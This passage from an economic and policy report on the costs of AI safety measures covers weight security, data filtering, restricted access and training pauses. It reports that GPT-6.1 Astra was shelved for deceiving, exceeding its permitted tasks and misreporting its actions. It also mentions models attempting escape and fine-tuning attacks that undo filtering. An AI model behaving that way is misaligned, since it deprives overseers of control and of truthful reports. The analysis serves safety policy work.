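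This part of the draft could still change. The draft asks for evidence on whether long-distance encrypted connections can withstand a state attacker. If they can, that would allow a looser rule. Researchers could also publish training methods that exchange much less data, and every developer could then use them.

### Signed code, shielded rooms and work in pairs

Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run inside an enclave. Researchers therefore can't type a command there, look at the result and try another, as they often do in exploratory research. If testing and signing each change took an hour, a researcher who usually tried 30 small changes in a working day would manage about eight.

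The rule matters less for experiments that don't use the protected weights, because developers can run unreviewed code in confined environments outside the enclaves. It most affects training, fine-tuning and interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings. Some of this research is safety work. For example, Anthropic's investigation of whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation would probably have taken longer under the SL5 rules.

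Buildings have to meet an adapted version of the US standards for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding blocks radio signals, and separate power equipment stops attackers from getting information through the electricity supply. Pairs of interlocking doors keep people from following an authorised person in. Staff can't bring in phones or hold video calls. Server racks in the enclaves need their own shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power.

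People who enter these rooms without an escort need the highest of five levels of vetting, and at least two of them must be present at all times. A room in use around the clock would need more than eight full-time employees to meet that rule, which would cost about $2.6 million a year at $150 an hour. Every computer on the isolated network is in such a room, so even researchers who never touch the weights need either the highest level of vetting or a permanent escort.

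The case for working in pairs is strong. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of employees with privileged access, or one in 200, are leaking secrets to a rival state, which is roughly the rate in the Manhattan Project. If spies were spread at random, both members would be spies in one pair in 40,000. A spy agency would try to place its people together, so the true benefit is smaller.

Vetting is harder for a company than for a government. Firms can use only records that private employers may legally see, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether that is enough to stop state spies. Staff at the top level are rechecked every 13 months, so a firm with 1,000 people at that level would repeat about 920 checks a year. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely a firm can watch its staff. Government clearance would allow deeper checks, but Thiergart considers the US process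 too slow for the AI industry, which employs many foreign citizens.

### Chips that take years to design

The computers that hold the weights also need protection from their own operating software and from anyone with physical access. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that prove their identity with a built-in key, refuse to run unsigned code and encrypt everything they send to one another. A chip must also be able to block the rest of the computer from accessing its memory and resist physical tampering while it works on unencrypted data.

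Current chips have only some of these features. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection depends on a secure area in the computer's main processor, whereas the draft would have the AI chip control it. Manufacturers also don't claim to protect their chips against physical attack. An attacker could also combine approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. Ascend-CC, a research design, might prevent this by having the chip's built-in software check that operations run in an approved order. A developer could instead allow only large, pre-checked blocks of operations, which wouldn't need the chip maker's help but would be harder to implement.

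Developers have to get these protections into a chip's design before the maker sends it to the factory. Shielding should likewise be part of a building's original construction, and a thoroughly vetted staff also has to be assembled in advance. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want developers to prepare now, so that SL5 is available by 2028 or 2029 and a firm can switch to it within six months of deciding to. According to the project's web page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the target is three to six months, and on the default path the industry will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

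A developer has to start paying for SL5 years before it knows whether it will need it. The spending resembles insurance, because the firm may never move a model onto the isolated network. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that creating this option doesn't by itself slow AI progress. Most of the restrictions on daily work begin only when the firm moves a model there.

### What SL5 would cost

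The draft standard includes no estimate of how much money, staff or computing SL5 would require, or how much it would slow research. Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report, estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. Even $20 billion would exceed Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

That figure probably overstates the cost of security, because Nevo doesn't separate the extra protection from the buildings, power and chips a developer needs anyway. If security added a tenth to the price of a $30 billion site, it would cost $3 billion, somewhat less than the invented firm paid for a year of running the old classifier.

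Estimates of the effect on research are even vaguer. RAND's experts disagreed widely about the cost of the measures most likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Thiergart describes the cost of extreme compartmentalization, in which each employee sees only a small part of the work, as "prohibitive", but doesn't give a figure. She also doubts that leading engineers would agree to move to remote data centres.

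Even a modest slowdown could be expensive. If the rules slowed development by 10%, a model that normally takes ten months to build would arrive a month late, and the hypothetical firm would lose about $0.83 billion in sales on each model. The 10% is a guess, and the real figure could be several times higher for work that needs the weights and close to zero for work that doesn't.

### Protecting ideas

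A rival could steal the methods that produced a model as well as its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, identifies 44 ways to steal such algorithmic insights and defines five security levels for protecting them. The weights are a few large files, but the insights are scattered across code, documents, messages, experiments and employees' memories. Some can be passed on in a few lines of code or a short conversation.

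A cap on outgoing data does almost nothing here. Dean treats the theft of one kilobyte from a month's most valuable insights as a serious loss. At 32,000 bytes per second, that would take about a thirtieth of a second. Working in pairs doesn't solve the problem either, because employees can memorise an idea and describe it later. If 0.5% of employees were leaking secrets, a group of 200 who knew the important ideas would include at least one leaker about 63% of the time:

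1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

With 30 people, the chance would fall to about 14%. That is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization their central principle. Their lowest two security levels mostly extend ordinary security practice. The third adds formal classification of ideas and controls on insiders. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might take years of preparation and government support.

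Researchers who can't discuss their work may repeat one another's experiments or miss a connection between two projects. A developer may also have to publish less, which makes it harder for others to copy its safety methods. A strict secrecy rule might have kept Cunningham and colleagues' probe design from being published, for example. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each developer decide which ideas are worth protecting, so a firm could keep its training methods secret and still publish its safety research. That works less well when the same method serves both training and safety, as a new form of reinforcement learning might.

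### Who else could pay

Some of these costs are less fixed than they look, but a proposal may move a cost to somebody else instead of reducing it.

| Help from outside | What it removes | What it shifts | What the developer still bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free standards | Much of each firm's design work | Writing and updating the rules | Applying the rules and checking the result |
| Protections built into chips | Repeated design work | Development, to chip makers and then to all their customers | A higher price, any lost speed and the replacement of old chips |
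| Government vetting | Some duplicate checks and gaps in private records | Investigation, to taxpayers | Waiting for clearance and a smaller pool of recruits |
| Government-owned data centres | Little | Construction, to taxpayers | Less control and work under the same restrictions |
| A common rule | Losses to less careful rivals covered by the rule | Nothing | Slower research and losses to rivals outside the rule |

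Building protections into chips offers the largest saving, because one design can serve every buyer. If the protections cost $500 million to develop and the maker sold five million chips, development would add $100 to the cost of each chip. But a single AI developer may lack the buying power to persuade a chip maker to add the protections, and the maker has little reason to if most customers don't want them.

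Government vetting could be better than any a company can do, and Nevo suggests that US agencies develop screening that balances security with fast hiring. He also proposes that they test AI companies' defences using real spies' methods and share threat intelligence. Government-owned data centres would mostly shift the cost rather than reduce it. Under Nevo's plan, a company would help run the site, as companies do at some national laboratories, but taxpayers would presumably cover most of the tens of billions.

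There is a good argument for having taxpayers help pay for securing model weights. Nevo points out that a company suffers only part of the harm when somebody compromises its model. If a foreign state planted a hidden weakness in the model for use in a war, the company's peacetime profits wouldn't change. Left alone, firms will therefore spend less on security than the public would want. Nevo reports that Google DeepMind, under version 2.0 of its safety framework, planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

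The other reason Nevo gives for underinvestment is competitive pressure, which a common rule could ease. In a separate report on compliance, RAND outlines four arrangements: government-enforced standards for high-risk developers, a government programme that authorises AI developers for federal use, an industry group that certifies its members, and self-regulation with closer government help. Only the first would clearly bind every competing developer in a country, and none would bind a rival abroad, so a US firm that accepted a 10% slowdown would still lose ground to a Chinese firm that didn't.

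Security slows people's work, and this seems to be the hardest drawback to reduce, but automation could help. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to write and run experiments inside the isolated network, where windowless rooms and travel wouldn't hinder them. Dean forecasts that as AI takes over research, a leading US company could cut the number of people who know its latest secrets from about 2,000 to 100. Better software could also help. RAND thinks that letting researchers use the weights without being able to copy them would significantly ease the conflict between security and productivity.

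These savings bring a new risk, because an AI model that runs experiments on the network could itself be an insider threat and may find weaknesses faster than any employee. The draft standard treats a misaligned model as a threat but leaves most of the specific defences for later versions. Monitoring those models would add the computing costs described earlier, and the monitors would need protection too.

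### Whether any defence could hold

Some of the experts RAND consulted doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Others thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. RAND defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, which is weaker than the "likely" in its definitions of SL1 to SL4.

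Past breaches support doubts that model weights can be protected from capable states. RAND lists breaches at several US intelligence agencies and at Iran's nuclear programme, all of which had invested heavily in security. Its 38 methods of attack include gaining access to isolated networks. Capable states also collect software flaws that nobody else knows about, and RAND cites a finding that such a flaw typically stays hidden from outsiders for five years. Once a state has paid to find a flaw, it can use it against many targets at little extra cost, while each target has to pay for its own defence.

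Repeated attempts make the odds worse. Dean counts a system as secure at a given level if it has a 95% chance of stopping an attack from the matching group. If a state made ten independent attempts over several years, at least one would succeed about 40% of the time:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Real attempts aren't independent, because defenders learn from the attacks they detect and attackers learn from their failures. But the calculation still shows why a developer can't treat SL5 as permanent.

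An imperfect defence can still be worth its cost if it delays the thief. Thiergart believes that no system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but that strong security would allow time to find better solutions and make attacks much more expensive. The cap on outgoing data also causes delay, and a thief who needed two years to copy a model would end up with an old one. The delay would shrink if models became smaller. Dean expects the size of leading models to start falling during 2027 as AI improves their efficiency. The weights of a model a tenth of the size could leak through the same connection in about ten weeks. To keep the two-year delay, the developer would have to tighten the cap, leaving even less room for legitimate work.

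## Capabilities withheld or never trained

Anyone with a model's weights can undo its refusal training, but can't uncover knowledge the model never learned. Developers can therefore lower some risks by giving up some of a model's capabilities, and they have four ways to do this.

| What the developer does | Procedure | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Filters the training data | Software scans the text before pretraining and removes passages on a dangerous subject | Every customer who would have used that knowledge |
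| Declines to train a skill | The developer leaves out the practice tasks that build the skill, or trains it into a separate version only | Customers who wanted the skill, and the developer, which can't sell it |
| Restricts who may use a skill | The developer trains the skill, blocks it for the public and opens it to approved users | Legitimate users without approval, and the developer, which has to check everyone else |
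| Doesn't release the model | The finished model stays inside the company | All prospective customers, and the developer, which has already paid for the training |

Filtering training data or declining to train a skill adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model, but restricting access raises it because the developer has to check users and keep monitoring them.

### Removing dangerous text before pretraining

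*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of filtering. The team wanted models that knew little about biological weapons, and used related but harmless facts as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and software searched the training data for those terms. The strong version of the filter removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the pretraining set. For the final stage of training, the team also tried having a small classifier read the flagged documents and put back the harmless ones, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%.

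The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The unfiltered model correctly answered about half of a standard set of multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology, where random guessing scores 25%. But always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess and ran a second test that hid the list of options. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on that harder test. They showed no apparent loss on general tests outside biology, though they were too small and too lightly trained to compete with commercial models.

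Anthropic found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is a third of the margin above guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

General knowledge, code and prose did not get significantly worse. The unfiltered model had so little knowledge of weapons that the test left little room for a larger effect.

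Anthropic's team also found that a classifier's test score is a poor guide to how well it filters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of six classifiers at sorting synthetic examples, but it was too expensive to run on the whole dataset. When the team used it only to double-check a smaller classifier's choices, the resulting model answered harmful questions slightly better than one trained without any filter. A developer that downloads a free filter would therefore have to train test models to find out whether the filter works on its data, which adds to the cost of adapting it.

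Both teams removed whole documents, so they also lost the harmless text in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related field. A small classifier marked each medical token. The model then either read the token without learning to predict it, or received a blank marker in its place.

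They measured the effect as a slowdown in training. If a model trained on filtered data with computing C predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with the smaller amount C′, then

slowdown = C ÷ C′.

In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing whole documents produced a slowdown of about 30-fold, while removing tokens produced one of more than 7,000-fold. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and no worse in other subjects. A stricter threshold removed more medical knowledge but lowered performance in all subjects.

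Filtering training data uses little computing. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier took 0.83% of the computing used for training. The entire filtering run used 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,900 chip-hours. That is about a seventh of the 20,000 chip-hours that the *Alignment Pretraining* team needed to train a model of the same size, so filtering's share of chip time may be well above 0.83%. But a developer can filter a dataset once and train many models on it.

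The team published its code and models. Stella Biderman, one of the paper's researchers, told Fortune (2025) that large companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. OpenAI does disclose that it filtered the data for its open-weights model, especially to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

### How well the removal lasts

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed from the pretraining data. The filtered models resisted the attack for 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. But the attack took only 17 hours on two H200 chips, and the researchers acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect attackers to be limited mainly by access to good data. The harmless research dataset they used cost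 more than $200,000 to produce, including its tests, and dangerous material would be harder to collect.

A much easier attack is to give the model the missing information. The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a further safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped this attack, but no defence O'Brien and colleagues tried survived fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. They point out that someone who can find the passage has less need of the model. That is less reassuring for current agents, which can search the web and combine many sources themselves.

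Filtering is still harder to undo than unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as much medical text to restore medical knowledge to their token-filtered model as to one treated with a leading unlearning method. Filtering also worked better as their models grew. They warn that this trend could reverse, because a very large model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages a filter misses. Nobody has published a test at the size of today's leading models.

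Developers of biology models already filter their pretraining data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and those of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. The study set out to measure how easily fine-tuning can restore what such models lack, which earlier work had not tested. *DETER* (2026) tries to make relearning harder by using the text that ordinary filtering would discard to suppress the model's knowledge of the subject during pretraining.

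### Training a skill into a part that can be switched off

A developer that declines to train a skill saves the computing that training would have used. For example, it can leave out reinforcement learning tasks that reward a model for writing exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. This gives weak protection by itself, because models learn many abilities in pretraining that nobody chose to teach. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) warns that a model may also combine harmless facts into a dangerous ability.

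A developer might want a skill in one version of a model but not in another. Training a separate model for each group of users would do this, but at $78 million each, the reported cost of GPT-4, five versions would cost $390 million.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes GRAM, a method for getting several versions of a model from one training run. GRAM adds a small module to each layer of the network for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared core learns from it only about half the time. General text trains the core, sometimes with a random module switched on, so that the core works with or without a module. Switching off a module after training removes most of what the model learned about that module's subject. Four modules can be switched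 on or off in 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

In a model with 800 million parameters, GRAM nearly matched the results of separately filtered models on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. It used a fifth of the computation needed to train five filtered models. GRAM also worked better when half the training data had no labels. It learned as much about the excluded subjects as an ordinary model learns in 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtered models.

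Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters, and their fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens. They don't know whether the separation survives training after pretraining, and they expect some developers to avoid the added complexity. GRAM is a promising design, but no company is known to use it in a commercial model.

### Skills reserved for approved users

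In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted their models' strongest hacking skills to selected users. According to Claw Times, a small news site, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April because it could find software flaws by itself. On 7 May, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security teams. According to Machine Herald (2026), a site where an AI model writes articles based on other outlets' reports, Sam Altman had dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing" days earlier.

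OpenAI's programme had three tiers. The first was the ordinary GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. The second let verified defenders use GPT-5.5 for work such as analysing malware and checking that a fix works. The third, GPT-5.5-Cyber, also allowed simulated attacks and controlled tests of exploits. In August, OpenAI added two new tiers for approved defenders, under the name Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argued that attackers would soon have such tools and that defenders should get them first.

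The release of GPT-6 Astra tested this system on a stronger model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said it was its first model to reach the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes the threshold as the potential to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI therefore limited the model's most advanced functions to a small group of testers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but the company wouldn't name them. OpenAI plans to admit more defenders through Daybreak once it is confident in the model's calibration.

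Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version can review code for security problems but refuses to create exploits. Security professionals outside the programme therefore bear most of the lasting loss. Ordinary subscribers waited only a little longer than the Daybreak organisations, though TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered launch annoyed users and that Altman apologised. OpenAI also loses sales, and Fortune reports that the company considers defensive security a critical source of revenue.

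Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. This avoids the cost of a second training run, and neither version has to lose ability in training. But the dangerous skills remain in the weights of both, and a jailbreak or a theft of the weights would expose them. Successfully filtering the training data or deleting a module would largely prevent this.

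### A finished model kept off the market

OpenAI gave up much more with GPT-6.1 Astra, announcing on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved the model's planned October release. It said the reason was the model's own behaviour, not the risk of people misusing its skills. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, went beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out, and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes relied on outside tools when that was unsafe.

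The model was also better than GPT-6 Astra at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Greek news site Reporter. Customers kept the older model but did not get these improvements. OpenAI had already paid to train the new model and lost the sales that the improvements would have brought.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and having it persist when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" but overstepped more often. Persistence and overstepping are probably separable in principle, since a determined human contractor can still ask before entering a locked room. If so, better engineering can reduce the trade-off, which will last only until OpenAI learns to train persistence without overstepping.

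### When the useful skill and the dangerous skill are the same

Withholding a dangerous capability may unavoidably remove some useful ones. Security engineers look for flaws to repair, and attackers may use the same skill to find flaws to exploit. If so, a developer can't remove the skill for attackers and keep it for engineers. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when abilities overlap this much, no method may be able to separate them cleanly. The Frontier Model Forum argues that removing all dual-use knowledge would severely reduce a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security. On this view, withholding a skill safely means losing at least the value it has for legitimate users.

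Dangerous and useful knowledge seem to overlap less for weapons, where filters removed specific facts with little damage elsewhere. But the experiments may understate the overlap, because they count every drop on the "dangerous" questions as a gain. One question in O'Brien and colleagues' test asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, something gene therapy researchers also need to know. A model that fails this question counts as safer, even though it is less useful to those researchers. Anthropic's team likewise found that overly aggressive filtering did most of its damage to ordinary chemistry and biology.

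In computer security, a developer can restrict actions instead of facts, as OpenAI does when it allows code review and blocks exploits. This preserves much of the value, but a description of a serious flaw still gives a skilled attacker a good start, and a defender may need a working exploit to prove that the flaw matters.

More precise tools can reduce the loss of useful capabilities. Filtering single tokens preserves more related knowledge than filtering whole documents, and better classifiers block fewer harmless requests. Developers can also restore a capability for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of dual-use knowledge only when it works for approved users. This makes use of a weakness of filtering, which is that a model can still use the removed knowledge when someone supplies it. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for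 the public and a complete one for trusted users. They expect that a developer could add the missing material later without retraining from scratch, though this would still be expensive for an attacker.

These methods restore the skill to approved users, which reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. Legitimate people who can't prove who they are or what they do, such as students, independent researchers and small foreign firms, still go without it.

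### What it costs to check users

If approved users get the full skill, the developer's yearly loss is roughly

V(1 − q) + nc,

where V is what all legitimate users would pay for the skill, q is the share of that spending by users who win approval, n is the number of applicants and c is the cost of checking each one.

Suppose a firm could earn $1 billion a year from advanced security work. If it sells only to approved customers, and they account for 90% of that revenue, it loses $100 million in sales. Checking 5,000 organisations a year, at 20 staff hours each and $150 an hour, costs another $15 million. If approved customers accounted for only half the revenue, the lost sales would be $500 million, so a slow or narrow approval process would hurt the firm far more than an expensive one.

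Free software can speed up identity checks, and developers could accept one another's approvals. But people still have to judge whether an unfamiliar firm does the work it claims, and check again as its staff change. An approved organisation can also have a malicious employee or a stolen account. If one in 1,000 did, a programme with 5,000 members would include about five. The developer therefore has to monitor approved users as well, which is harder because much of their work looks like an attack.

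### When rivals offer the same skill

Withholding a capability becomes more costly and less useful when a rival sells it, because both legitimate customers and attackers can switch to the rival. The developer could then lift its restriction and gain sales from that point on, but it would not recover the sales it had already missed, and some of the customers who left might never return.

Events in spring 2026 were milder than that. OpenAI had a comparable product about a month after Anthropic's preview, but it also restricted access, so an unapproved customer of one company couldn't simply buy the capability from the other. The two companies had no formal agreement, but each one's restrictions reduced the other's losses. This could end as soon as either company, or a third developer, sold openly.

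Models that anyone can download are a more lasting threat to such restrictions. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these models trailed the best closed ones by only six to twelve months. With that gap, the invented firm would lose roughly $58 million to $115 million on its security work before a similar capability was freely available, after which withholding it would do little for safety. The delay could still be valuable if defenders with early access used it to repair flaws.

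A common rule would protect more of the developer's sales, but security researchers without approval would have no lawful supplier.

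## Delaying a launch or a training run

A developer that delays a model loses whatever the model could have done during the delay. If it holds back a finished model, only the launch is delayed, and the chips that trained the model can start on the next one. If it pauses a training run, it has to find other work for the chips, and every later model may be late too.

### What a month's delay costs

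The most visible loss is sales, about $0.83 billion a month for the invented firm. The firm keeps selling its older model, so it misses only the 20% in extra sales that the new one would have brought.

A training pause can also leave equipment idle. Suppose the firm divides its computing as Gan's leading lab does, with 50% for research on stronger models, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. It spends $15 billion a year on serving customers, so the chips for research on stronger models cost about $16.7 billion a year, or $1.4 billion a month. The firm would have paid for those chips anyway, so it can't add their cost to the lost sales. Its loss from leaving them idle is the delay to the models they would have trained. The idle time is a separate expense only if the firm has to rent more chips to catch up.

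A month's delay also costs customers $0.83 billion if they would have got $2 of value for every $1 they paid for the new model. This loss doesn't appear in the developer's accounts, but it matters to anyone deciding whether a government should impose a delay.

Finally, the developer can fall behind rivals, because a company that releases first may become the market leader and keep the customers it wins.

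Free tools help only by shortening the wait. If shared test software cut a 30-day wait to 20 days, the hypothetical firm would save about $270 million but still lose about $550 million. A rule that made every competitor wait would keep the firm from losing ground to rivals. The firm would still have no new model to sell in the meantime, it would still need to find other work for its research chips, and users would still wait.

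### A model of the race

How much a common rule helps therefore depends on how strongly competition pushes developers to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate this pressure during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The paper considers three labs, which at full speed put 50% of their computing into research on stronger models and get through the period in 18 months.

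A lab that spends less on research arrives later. If x is its research share and T(x) is the number of months it takes, then

e^(γT(x)) = 1 + (x₀ ÷ x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

where x₀ is the full-speed share of 50% and T₀ is 18 months. Gan sets ε to ½, so four times the computing only doubles the pace of research. Computing doubles every six months, which with ε at ½ means that research capacity doubles every year, and γ is the growth rate that produces this doubling. After 18 months capacity has grown by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.83. If a lab halves its research share to 25%, the formula gives

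2^(T/12) = 1 + √2 × (2.83 − 1) ≈ 3.59

T = 12 × log₂(3.59) ≈ 22.1 months.

Halving research therefore delays arrival by only about four months. The lab slows by less than half because of the square root, and its computing power keeps growing during the delay, so it has more chips for the later stages.

The benefit of arriving later comes from safety research. Gan calculates the monthly risk of a catastrophe, meaning a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI, as

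risk = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model of a given ability in use, k is the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. At a 5% safety share, a year of research adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies the risk at every later stage by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. A slower lab reaches each stage with more knowledge but spends longer there. In Gan's main scenario, the extra knowledge lowers risk more than the extra time raises it. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only lengthen the exposure, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

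The labs also compete for a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08, so a year multiplies them by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

These pieces determine when a lab will accept one more month of delay. Under a common rule, the prize goes to one of the labs whatever the speed, so the industry accepts the month if it lowers the cumulative risk by at least 0.25 percentage points, the monthly rate at which Gan discounts future income. A racing lab wants a much larger reduction:

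3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%

The first term is three times as high as under a common rule because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The second term is the chance of taking the prize from two rivals. The 7.5% is the monthly gain in the odds of winning it, and the 0.5 is the prize's share of what the industry stands to win. So a racing lab's hurdle is 33 times as high as the industry's.

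| Case | Computing spent on research | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule without that limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

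Restraint by one lab achieves much less than the common rule. If one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06% of computing, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. On Gan's figures, a month's delay by all three labs would lower the probability from 75% to about 73%, while a month's delay by one would lower it to about 74.3%.

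Requiring more safety research without limiting speed also helps less than one might expect. In Gan's model, when every lab must spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, the racing labs respond by raising research from 50% to 75%, so the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75.0% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on research lowers it to 4.1%.

Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on how fast they develop models. Its audits could still lower risk by leading companies to do more or better safety work, but each company gains as much from speeding up as before. Writing the four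 measures into law would make them binding but would not change that gain.

Gan also finds that one kind of sharing would slow the race. If every lab immediately published its research on stronger models, none could get ahead, and each lab's work would advance all the others. In the model, the labs then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. This is more a thought experiment than a policy, because real publication comes late, leaves out a lot and reaches foreign rivals. The result does explain why giving away safety tools doesn't change the pace of the race, since the tools don't affect who develops stronger models first.

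### How far to trust the figures

Gan describes the inputs as illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation, and nobody has measured either. Gan then adjusted the strength of the contest until the labs chose to put 50% into research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race that hard, but not whether they do.

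With some inputs, the model can't produce the assumed race, however strong the contest for the prize is. This happens if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, or if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, which is below that second limit, but argues that the model's probability should be higher because the model assumes a fast takeoff and the surveys' estimates don't. If the probability at full speed is 25%, a common rule still lowers it to 3.8%. Averaged over two ways of doing the calculation, the contest then accounts for 44% of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 65% in the main scenario.

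A bigger weakness is that the labs in the model earn nothing from customers while they develop. Apart from a small discount for waiting, Gan counts only the ground lost to rivals, not lost sales or lost benefits to users. This is why a common rule can cut research to almost nothing for 69 months, and why the labs with a 25% safety share put every remaining chip into research and leave none for customers. No real company could do either for long. The comparison between one lab's restraint and a common rule is probably more reliable than the 69-month figure, because it depends less on the labs being indifferent to income.

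### What companies paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 but continued some research. Most of the pauses involved reinforcement learning and its "environments", the sets of automatically scored tasks on which a model practises.

| Developer and time | What stopped | For how long | Work done meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its main reinforcement learning environments | About a month | Rebuilding the system and rechecking the tasks |
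| OpenAI, after the July incident | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, after the July incident | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and safety tests |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Building a classifier that catches escape attempts |
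| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | AI agents trying to break out of the company's own systems |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | Moving staff to safety and security |

Delays could continue after the official pause ended. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped its leading models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then checked each kind of work before letting it restart. OpenAI moved safety research to safer systems first, and by 18 August a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments after it restarted the large run.

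Anthropic's spring effort had costs beyond training. The company redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. At $150 an hour, three months of the engineers' time would cost about $12 million, probably much less than the value of the features customers didn't get. During the freeze on environments, the company flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and scores that a model could cheat.

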